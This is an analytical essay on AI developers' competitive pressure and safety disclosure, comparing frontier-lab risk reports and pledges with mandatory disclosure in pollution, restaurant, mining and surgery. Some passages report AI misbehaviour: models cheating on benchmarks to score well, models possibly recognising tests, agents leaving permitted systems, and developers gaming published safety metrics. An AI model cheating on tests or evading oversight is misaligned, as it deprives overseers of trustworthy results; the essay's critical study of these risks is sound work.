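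In July 2026, employees of the leading companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that rests on the same reasoning. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody has the tools to pace progress across the field. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,224 a day later, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Amodei signed it.

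The letter is good evidence that many insiders feel held back by what rivals might do, but weaker evidence that their employers would slow down if they could trust one another, because signing committed nobody to anything. According to an estimate quoted by thezvi, about 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, but only 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The signatories also disagreed about the remedy. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction to a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, would rather the companies designed the mechanisms themselves before the government stepped in.

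In a comment that thezvi reproduces, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI says he wants more domestic transparency about training, safeguards and the internal use of models, but that transparency alone won't solve an international race, which also needs commitments that each side can verify. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a critic of the letter, doubts that oversight would solve anything once AI systems improve themselves. If he is right, two developers could each verify that the other follows the best available practice and still build something neither can control, though verification might make it easier for them to stop together.

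### Promises that depend on competitors

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when they appear. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the thirteen frameworks that existed in October 2025 and found that at least six, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred to risk relative to competitors' models. That count is generous, because Amazon, for instance, wrote only of comparing its models with "publicly available research or existing tools", which might not include a competitor's model.

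Anthropic's clause said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent measures. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI's clause set stricter conditions for relaxing its safeguards. OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm the rival's lapse, judge that relaxing would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, admit the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

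This argument has some merit, because if criminals can already get dangerous help from one model, strict safeguards on another may annoy its customers and protect nobody. But Williams and colleagues show that a developer would have to know a lot about its rival before relying on this argument. It must establish that the rival's model is as capable as it fears, and developers struggle to measure even their own models' capabilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. A developer must also establish that the rival's safeguards are weaker, although rivals keep some of them secret.

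The developer must then show that relaxing its own safeguards would add little risk. For misuse, this is true only if criminals know about the competitor's laxer model, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from using both models together. The harm from accidents such as bad medical advice grows with the number of users, so a second careless product adds to it. If each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%.

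Even if each company judges risk accurately, small increases could add up to a large one. If six companies in turn each accept a 5% increase over the existing risk, the total rises by 34%, though no company considers its own increase serious. Other developers could also lower their safety standards to match one careless competitor. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading its regulator to allow weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

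When a company publishes these clauses, customers and legislators can see that its promise has conditions. If the company later announces that it is relaxing a safeguard, reporters can write about it. The announcement may also give a claimant evidence, since a company that once guarded against a danger can't easily argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

Publishing a clause that lets a company loosen its restrictions can also lead rivals to adopt one. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed for loosening its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic broadened the clause in October 2024, Google DeepMind added one in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April. These dates are consistent with copying but don't prove it, since companies under the same pressure could have reached the same idea independently. Rivals can also infer from each clause that the company's care is conditional,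 which may lower the p in their own calculations.

A conditional promise can be useful, however. "We will be careful as long as you are" carries an implied threat, and such threats can sustain cooperation in repeated games if both sides see each other clearly. If a developer wrongly concludes that a rival has no safeguards because the rival keeps them secret, it relaxes its own. The rival notices and does the same, which makes the mistaken belief true. Verified disclosure of safeguards would prevent this mistake. But if disclosure reveals a real lapse, it also gives every other developer a justification for relaxing its safeguards, unless someone penalizes the careless company.

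### What to share, and with whom

The facts most suitable for general publication are those about safety practice, such as which tests a developer ran, how long it spent on them, who took part and why it decided to release the model. Publishing them raises p and reveals little to a rival about how far behind it is. Askell and colleagues also suggest letting outsiders visit the laboratory, and increasing openness in small steps so that neither side has much to gain from cheating at any one stage. Developers should share safety methods too, because rivals lose less speed by testing when the tests are cheaper or faster.

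Disclosing the capabilities of unreleased AI models, or a developer's progress in automating its own research, requires more care. If the race is close and decisive, telling rivals could set off the rush that Armstrong and colleagues describe. Governments still need this information to prepare, so models of the race support sharing it in confidence with an authority or an outside evaluator. Secrecy achieves much less once an AI model is on sale, because rivals can buy access and test it themselves.

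Developers can also share capabilities as part of a deal. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being first are high, the pact works only if the laggard is neither too far behind nor too close.

An evaluator could also examine each company in detail and tell its rivals only whether it had kept to the agreed precautions. This would reduce the competition-law problem of companies discussing their release plans directly. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations plays a similar role in the American nuclear industry, inspecting plants and spreading good practice among their operators. Askell and colleagues suggest that the institute works better than the chemical industry's voluntary program because a government regulator monitors it and can impose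 penalties.

Information about safety and information about capability sometimes overlap. A test of whether a model can help design a biological weapon measures both, and a developer's account of its safeguards may hint at what they are for. A company can therefore cite the danger of a race to withhold something that is merely embarrassing. Anthropic's redactions to a report on AI acceleration by METR, an outside evaluator, raise this problem, since readers can't judge the reason for a redaction without seeing the redacted text. Someone other than the company has to see the full text and decide whether the reason is genuine.

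## What mandatory disclosure achieved in other industries

Long before anyone proposed disclosure rules for AI, American authorities made factories, restaurants, mine owners and heart surgeons publish facts about the harm they might do. Economists have since tried to work out what changed. Conduct changes for many reasons, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate them, so the better studies compare firms that had to disclose with similar firms that didn't. They also check whether the danger fell along with the published number, which it sometimes didn't.

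### Pollution figures that the polluters supply

A 1986 law requires American manufacturing plants to report how much of any listed toxic chemical they release if they emit more than a threshold amount. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures as the Toxics Release Inventory. The reporting rule lets each plant decide how much to cut, if anything, and relies on neighbors, reporters and investors to press for reductions.

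Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, examined whether the figures that the EPA released in June 1989 were news to journalists and investors. Shares in the reporting companies did worse than expected from the market's movements, so investors evidently learned something from the figures. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013) finds that the size of the market response differed among three highly polluting industries. Disclosure also affected house prices. After the EPA expanded the inventory in 1998, news coverage lowered the prices of homes near the largest polluters, but only within half a mile.

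None of this shows that the plants became cleaner. Reported releases fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1999, and the EPA attributed much of the drop to publication. But no record of these emissions existed before the inventory, so nobody can tell whether they were already falling. The reporting requirement also took effect across the whole country at once, which left no obvious group of exempt plants for comparison. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, a working paper on oil refineries, describes the inventory's role in the reductions as a common belief and notes that the existing evidence came mainly from share prices.

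Some of the reported fall may not have happened. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the plants' reports with readings from EPA air monitors and found that the monitors did not always show similar reductions. It also checked the first digits of the reported figures against Benford's law, which says that in many natural sets of numbers about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. Invented numbers often fail to fit this pattern.

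Later studies were more favorable to the plants. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) reports that improvement using the same first-digit law, and a more recent test of the inventory's data found no sign of widespread manipulation. However, a plant that halved every figure it reported would still pass the first-digit test, because halving them all leaves the pattern intact, and only a monitor outside the plant's fence would catch it.

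### Restaurant grades and an outbreak of salmonella

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants post their hygiene inspection results as letter grades in their windows, starting in January 1998. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but according to Choices they could not punish a restaurant that scored above 60, and only 25% of restaurants would have earned an A.

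Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) found that restaurant hygiene grade cards in Los Angeles raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score, but afterwards an A brought in 5% more than a B. Inspectors might have been marking more generously, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions for food-borne illness. They compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and food-borne illness with other digestive disorders, and concluded that the cards had cut food-borne admissions by 20%.

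Some cities in the county let restaurants choose whether to display the card, and hygiene there improved nearly as much as where display was mandatory. That fits the unravelling argument, though Jin and Leslie point out that these restaurants may have expected that they would soon have to display it.

The study became the model case for disclosure. Fung and colleagues based much of their account of good transparency on it, and even critics such as Ben-Shahar and Schneider once cited the grades as a success. Nearly 30 jurisdictions have since adopted grades.

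Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader had accepted the 20% figure and were using it to design a trial in Seattle. When they extended the hospital records from five years to 26 for *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), they found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state just before the grade cards arrived. Its main source appears to have been a single egg ranch. Illness was already falling across the region by 1998. That year, reported salmonella fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighboring Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants.

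The original analysis produced the same "effect" when applied to the southern counties that had changed nothing. It also relied on the assumption that food-borne illness and other digestive disorders followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when one was falling and the other rising. Correcting that assumption and using southern California as the comparison makes the effect disappear. Food-borne admissions fell by about 17% in both Los Angeles and the counties around it.

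Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the decline in Los Angeles is still pronounced compared with central and northern California, but accepted that it is not significant compared with the rest of southern California. Ho and colleagues tested whether the cards had also led restaurants in nearby counties to clean up, which would hide a real effect, and found no significant spillovers. The southern comparison is better because the outbreak was in southern California.

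The cards may still have improved health, however. In one of the corrected models, the estimated effect of compulsory display on admissions is zero, but the margin of error runs from roughly an 18% fall to a 22% rise. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho and colleagues say that better designs lack the statistical power to detect even substantial effects. They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. The scores warrant caution for a separate reason, which is that the Transparency Policy Project reports evidence that inspectors have become more lenient over time and that grading led to grade inflation in San Diego.

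Diners in San Francisco, like those in Los Angeles, responded to hygiene information. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a collaboration with the review site Yelp to show hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. Purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others. A warning shown only on the worst-scoring restaurants' pages cut purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that had received one were less likely to get another. The city already had the scores, so much of the effect came from how they were presented.

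### Public safety records moved into financial reports

The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 law on financial regulation, requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. Anyone could already look up these records elsewhere, so new information can't explain any change in behavior. This makes the requirement a purer test of whether displaying information more prominently has an effect.

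*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners were registered with the SEC to mines whose owners were not. Safety citations and injuries both fell. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* reports that the working paper covered 151 registered owners and found about 11% fewer citations per hour of inspection and 13% fewer injuries. A conference version put both declines at about 11%. Labor productivity also fell, though the conference version describes that evidence as only suggestive.

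Although costly, the drop in productivity makes the safety result more believable. Managers can lower an injury count by discouraging miners from reporting injuries, but that wouldn't reduce output per worker the way slower, more careful work would. Government inspectors also write the citations, so mine owners can't lower that count by underreporting. If the result is right, disclosure led companies to give up some output for safety, which commercial pressure discourages.

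Managers probably cared because of how investors would react, so the disclosures could work even if miners never read them. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, an early version of the study, found that a company's value fell by an average of 0.39% ($3.9 million for a company worth $1 billion) when it disclosed that one of its mines had received an imminent danger order.

The study's main weakness is that SEC-registered owners differ from other owners. If something else, such as extra press attention, made those companies more careful in the same years, the comparison would overstate the effect of disclosure.

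### Better numbers from healthier patients

New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990, and added individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. Deaths after bypass surgery then fell, and several early studies credited the report cards with dramatic improvements in care.

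In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) examined which patients were getting bypass surgery. They used nationwide records of elderly Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994, including nearly a million who had bypass surgery and almost 1.8 million who had a heart attack. The method relies on the heart-attack patients because report cards shouldn't change who is in that group. Although a surgeon can decline to operate on someone, a hospital can't easily turn away a patient who is having a heart attack.

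Like earlier researchers, Dranove and colleagues found that deaths within a year of surgery fell by about one percentage point relative to other states. But bypass patients in the two states also became roughly 4 to 5% less ill relative to those elsewhere, judging by their hospital use in the previous year, while heart-attack patients showed no such change. In a survey the researchers cite, 63% of cardiac surgeons said that the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

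Sicker patients fared worse as a result. Among heart-attack patients who had already been in hospital during the previous year, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks rose by about half a point. Deaths in this group rose significantly in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. Healthier patients had more bypass operations for little benefit, and hospital spending went up. The one real gain was that teaching hospitals took on more of the severely ill heart-attack patients. Dranove and colleagues concluded that, on balance, the report cards did harm, at least in the short run.

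A surgeon's published death rate can fall even as more patients die. Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 healthier patients, of whom 2% die, and 50 sicker ones, of whom 10% die. That is 7 deaths in 150 operations, or 4.7%. If the surgeon instead turns away 25 of the sicker patients, and 20% of those die without surgery, the published rate drops to 3.6%, but total deaths among the same 150 patients rise from 7 to 9.5.

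Adjusting results for patients' illness may not stop surgeons from avoiding risky patients, because statisticians can adjust only for what is in their data, and a surgeon who examines the patient knows more. Weak surgeons have an extra reason to prefer healthy patients, because their results with those patients look almost as good as anyone's. Even a good surgeon who performs few operations may avoid risky patients, because a couple of unlucky deaths can ruin their reputation.

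The study covers at most the first four years of the programs, and surgeons may have improved or retired later. Dranove and colleagues don't think report cards are harmful in general. They suggest reporting on all patients with an illness, not just those who have an operation, which would remove most of the gain from turning patients away.

### When disclosure worked

| Disclosure | Published measure | Who could act on it | Who checked it | How to improve only the number | Result |
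|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxics Release Inventory | Amount of each chemical | Investors, home buyers | Mostly the plant itself | Under-report | Reported releases down about 40%, true fall unknown |
| Restaurant grades | One letter | Diners | County inspectors | Benefit from lenient marking | Higher scores, more revenue for an A, effect on illness unproven |
| Mine-safety records | Citations, danger orders, injuries | Investors | Government inspectors, for citations | Discourage injury reports | Citations and injuries down 11 to 13% |
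| Surgical report cards | One adjusted death rate | Patients, referring doctors | State agencies | Refuse the sickest patients | Fewer deaths after surgery, worse outcomes for sicker patients |

These cases suggest that disclosure succeeds when the measure is simple and comparable, its audience has a real alternative, someone independent checks it, and there is little room to improve the number without improving what it measures. Diners could read the card at a restaurant's door and choose to eat somewhere else nearby. Investors in mines could sell their shares, and the citations disclosed to them came from inspectors.

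The conditions don't seem to matter equally. The surgical report cards had a simple number, an audience that could go elsewhere, and a state agency calculating the results, but they still did harm because surgeons could choose their patients. Mine-safety records are much more complicated than a letter grade, yet the evidence of real improvement is strongest for them. Writing about disclosure focuses mostly on simplicity, largely because of the Los Angeles restaurant grades, but independent checking and resistance to gaming may deserve more attention. Four cases can't settle this, and simplicity may have mattered less for mines because their owners had investors who read financial reports professionally.

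The wider literature doesn't contradict this reading, but it gives little reason for optimism about disclosure. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which report cards for nursing homes had a minimal effect on patients' choices, and in which school grades affected house prices for a while, then lost influence because they fluctuated randomly. They also cite a 2014 review that found little data to show that disclosure policies work. *The economics of disclosure and financial reporting regulation*, a review of company-reporting rules, finds mixed results in the United States and suggests that differences in outcomes across countries depend largely on how well the rules are enforced. The evidence on newer rules is even thinner. Maciá (2023), in *Mandatory Disclosure for Ethical Supply Chains*, found few empirical studies of whether supply-chain disclosure puts any pressure on companies.

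### Frontier AI under the same conditions

Frontier AI has no agreed measure of safety. A hygiene inspector's checklist draws on long experience of what makes diners ill, but nobody has shown which test results predict serious harm from an AI model. A single official score would therefore be premature and might do damage. Leslie gave a similar warning about extending report cards to health insurers in an interview with Stanford GSB (2005). He said that consumers want different things from an insurer, and that insurers might chase the best grade even if it rested on the wrong criteria. Buyers of AI also have different concerns, such as leaked files for a bank or weapons for a biosecurity official, so several narrow measures would serve them better than a single grade.

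Customers and investors have only a few alternatives, and switching between them achieves nothing if all the leading developers are careless about the same danger. The mine study is encouraging because the people who read the disclosures were not the people harmed, as is often true with AI. But a dangerous mine can cost its owner money through fines, interrupted work and claims by injured miners, while an AI developer may pay little for harm to strangers, which would give its investors less reason to sell.

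Like chemical plants that measure their own emissions, AI developers run most of their safety tests themselves. Outsiders who buy access to a released model can test it independently, as an air monitor outside a plant's fence checks its emissions, but they can't test models that a company uses only internally.

The surgeons' example is the most worrying for AI, because a developer has even more control over its results than a surgeon has. It can choose easy tests, on which strong and weak safeguards look alike, just as good and bad surgeons look alike on healthy patients. It can also train a model to refuse the published test questions but not similar requests worded differently. If the law required it to publish how often its model gave harmful answers, it could lower the rate by making the model refuse everyone who asks about viruses, including doctors.

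The remedies also apply to AI. Dranove and colleagues advised counting everyone with the illness. For AI, this would mean that developers report on every powerful model they train, including those they never sell, and every test they begin, including those they abandon. Los Angeles inspected restaurants at random times, and AI evaluators can similarly keep their test questions secret until the day of the test.

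The analogy breaks down over the number of firms and the kind of harm. Jin and Leslie had revenue data for 13,544 restaurants. With only a handful of frontier developers, no study will be able to compare a large group that discloses with a large group that doesn't, so the effect of AI disclosure laws may never be measurable to the same standard. (Having few firms does make inspection easier. Los Angeles had to visit some 20,000 restaurants about twice a year.)

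Serious harm from AI may also be too rare for an accident record to be a good measure of a developer's safety. A developer with a 1% chance of a disaster each year has a 90% chance of a clean record over ten years. One that is twice as dangerous has an 82% chance, so a clean decade does little to distinguish the safer developer from the more dangerous one. Los Angeles averaged 213 hospital admissions a year for salmonella in the late 1990s, and even food poisoning varied too much for Ho and colleagues to reliably detect a 20% change.

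Mining offers a way around this, because its published records include citations and danger orders as well as injuries. The equivalent for AI would be near misses, such as a safeguard that failed in testing or an agent that left the systems it had permission to use, whether or not anyone was harmed. Publishing raw counts would penalize the developers that searched hardest for failures, just as publishing death rates penalized surgeons who took difficult cases. To avoid this, the mine study counted citations per hour of inspection, and a disclosure rule for AI could likewise require developers to publish how much testing it took to find each failure.

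## What AI developers publish and what they leave out

Frontier developers already publish a lot about safety, mostly in system cards, safety frameworks and risk reports. A system card accompanies a new model and describes the tests the developer ran, the dangers they revealed and the safeguards the developer added. A safety framework is the developer's standing policy on such dangers. A risk report, the newest of these documents, covers a developer's models together, including some that only its own staff use, and estimates how much danger they pose overall.

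A detailed system card can still fail to show how dangerous a model is. Transformer cites an independent analyst who praised OpenAI for publishing its tests of whether o1-preview, a 2024 model, could help with biological weapons. But the tests used multiple-choice questions as a proxy for the real task, and the analyst couldn't tell from the results whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk. The analyst wasn't sure that OpenAI could either. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that none of thirteen AI companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the test questions may do better on the test than in real use.

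### Reading one risk report

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The August 2026 edition is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). One part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developer didn't intend. There, Anthropic supports its risk assessment with eight numbered claims, lists the argument's limitations, such as that models may realize they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes, and includes a review of the assessment written by its own model, Claude. Anthropic rates the risk as "low", up from "very low" in February. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that it raised the rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

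A careful reader can check Anthropic's reasoning about misalignment risk. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rewrites the company's claims as a formula that adds up the risks from several types of misalignment, with each risk expressed as a product of probabilities. Anyone who disagrees with Anthropic's conclusion can therefore say which step they reject. The post identifies the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities as the most important one, and notes that Anthropic gives no value for one term in the formula.

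The evidence behind each step is much harder to check. For example, the report covers "Model 2", which is more capable than anything Anthropic sells. Outsiders can't test it because the company has no plans to release it. Even professional reviewers can have this problem. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the outside evaluator METR, is based only on the internal version of the report.

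The same report describes a failure that no outside reader could have discovered. Anthropic runs filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic concedes that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of those vendors. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging, so staff could find the affected conversations only by going back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic published the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) while the filters were still off.

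Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had typed. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the other 440 came from exercises in which testers were trying to get harmful answers. Those numbers are reassuring if Claude is good at spotting high-risk conversations, but readers can't find out how many it missed.

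### Scores for openness

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their flagship models. The items include the main sources of training data, the energy used in training, safety testing methods and how people use the product.

In the latest edition, from December 2025, the average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one.

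The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, partly because the method changed. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, which prompted them to release new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025 the researchers changed many indicators, added companies that had never taken part, and gathered the information themselves for six companies that submitted no report, including Anthropic. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) advises caution about the drop for this reason. The added companies don't account for all of it, though, because Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14 and Anthropic's by 5. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had once released. AI21 Labs, for instance, published its training energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

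In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including testing models before release, guarding them against theft and reporting their limitations. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights (the files a thief would need to run a model), and eleven scored zero.

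A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a commitment, not that the company broke it. A company might guard its weights well without disclosing how. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. But if outsiders can't tell whether a company kept a promise, the promise gives it little reason to spend money on keeping it. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that companies publish a report about six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did about it and whether they would have done it anyway.

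The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) goes further by grading companies' conduct. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. The table gives some of the grades, including those for existential safety, which covers preparations against disasters on the scale of human extinction.

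| Company | Information sharing | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | C+ | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | B- | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | B- | C+ | D | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | F | D+ |
| xAI | D | D- | F | F |

Anthropic's grade for information sharing is two full letters higher than its grade for existential safety, so a company can be open about its work while the experts think poorly of its preparations. The transparency index doesn't measure how good those preparations are. A developer that fully described a weak testing program could earn the same points as one that fully described a strong program. IBM's score of 95, for example, doesn't measure how easily a criminal could misuse its models.

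The safety index doesn't directly measure safety either. As eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out, the grades don't certify how safely a model performs in use. The experts choose their own weights and see mostly what companies disclose, so a careful but secretive company could get a poor grade. Four of the nine companies did not return the survey. Even the information-sharing grade covers more than disclosure, since one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 public statement on superintelligence, which is a political position.

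These rankings seem to get companies to disclose information. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies answered the institute's survey for the first time in the winter 2025 edition. This is progress on the first step towards changing how companies act, but answering a questionnaire costs a company far less than delaying a model.

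### Late reports and a withdrawn pledge

Under the White House commitments, companies agreed to publish reports on all significant new models they released to the public. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information on the model's safety tests, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. OpenAI had ranked first in the study of the commitments, which used evidence from before GPT-4.1's release.

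Transformer observes that for weeks it was unclear whether Google had tested the model for dangerous capabilities at all. Google's defenders argued that the commitments set no deadline, which may be a correct reading of the text. However, a late report arrives after customers have chosen their model and any early misuse has happened.

Anthropic made a bigger change when it withdrew its promise to pause training. The company published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk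 acceptable. The old policy set capability levels and the protections each would require, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24 and removed the pledge. Anthropic instead publishes the periodic risk reports and a "roadmap" of safety goals. One goal was to build an internal system that could get past its weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to find such weaknesses through its bug bounty program. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal in October, almost three months early. The original wording and target date remain online, so readers can confirm that Anthropic didn't later make the goal easier. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and decided that it had passed.

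PC Gamer reported that the main reason for dropping the pledge was that stopping alone achieves little while everyone else continues. Karnofsky (2026), giving his own views and not Anthropic's in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The pledge was also difficult to keep if nobody could tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

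The argument about rivals has some force. If the most careful developer stops and the others don't, less careful companies will build the same dangerous models. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and a pledge that lasts only until it becomes expensive gives outsiders very little assurance. Some outsiders had relied on Anthropic's pledge. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that, in almost every conversation he had with Anthropic employees about the policy, they told him to treat it as an explicit commitment and to hold the company to it.

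Anthropic keeps earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy online, so critics could see exactly what it had removed. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that the company now relies on arguments it finds reasonable instead of hard limits, but credits it for dropping the commitment openly rather than silently breaking it later. Readers' comments also led Anthropic to clarify two passages in April, including the definition of when AI has doubled the pace of progress.

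Publicity did not save the pledge. Everybody who cared knew about the change, so the chance of exposure (d, in the terms used earlier) was 1. The penalty (S) seems to have been small. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was larger than in the entire first half. It might have grown even faster with the pledge in place, but any loss of customers was too small to notice. Competitors didn't use the change to look more responsible, either. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement.

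Anthropic can still pause when it wants to, and in November 2026 Amodei announced the six-week training delay described earlier. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reports that he said no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if progress on safety disappointed him. Under the old policy, outsiders could at least argue about whether a stated condition for stopping had been met, but now they have to wait for the company to announce its decision.

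The thresholds have also changed. Anthropic had revised its February policy four times by the time *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and its August risk report lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic logs these changes, and some may be improvements. But a reader comparing the company's February and August conclusions first has to check whether it applied the same thresholds in both.

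### Objections to relying on publication

Critics' main complaint is that companies decide what to report. *AISN #86*, a November 2026 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, describes a statement the center organized, with more than 1,000 signatories. The statement accuses Anthropic of cultivating an image as the responsible developer while watering down its commitments. The choice of topics in Anthropic's risk reports gives some support to this charge of safety-washing. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi finds it odd that the August report leaves cyberattacks out of its core threats. Anthropic says they aren't catastrophic enough on their own, yet cybersecurity incidents led the company to raise its misalignment rating.

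A company's account of its own failings can also be selective. In 2024 Anthropic listed the ways it had fallen short of its policy in the first year, including finishing a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. In response, it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Anthropic was honest to report the lapse, but the company itself had found the breach, judged it harmless and then changed the rule.

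Companies do also publish unflattering information. In August, a few months before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic disclosed eleven months without weapons filters. Even a selective report gives critics a fixed text to check against later events. This is a fair defense of Anthropic's disclosure, but it doesn't help with a company that would have kept quiet. A better answer is to have outsiders choose the tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the startup Gray Swan ran leading models through the same 17 benchmarks. The share of tests in which a model cheated to get a good score ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A developer choosing its own tests would have little reason to publish the second figure. Gray Swan's method only works for models that outsiders can use, so it would not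 cover a system like Model 2.

A second objection is that a duty to publish bad news may discourage people from looking for it. Suppose a team thinks there is a 20% chance that a safeguard has failed. An investigation would cost $1 million, and catching the failure early would save the company $10 million. The expected saving is $2 million, so the team investigates. Now suppose the company must publish any failure it finds, at a cost of $8 million in bad press and lost sales. The expected saving falls to $400,000, which is less than the cost of the investigation, so the team has a financial reason not to investigate. Staff may also stop writing problems down if they think their notes could become public.

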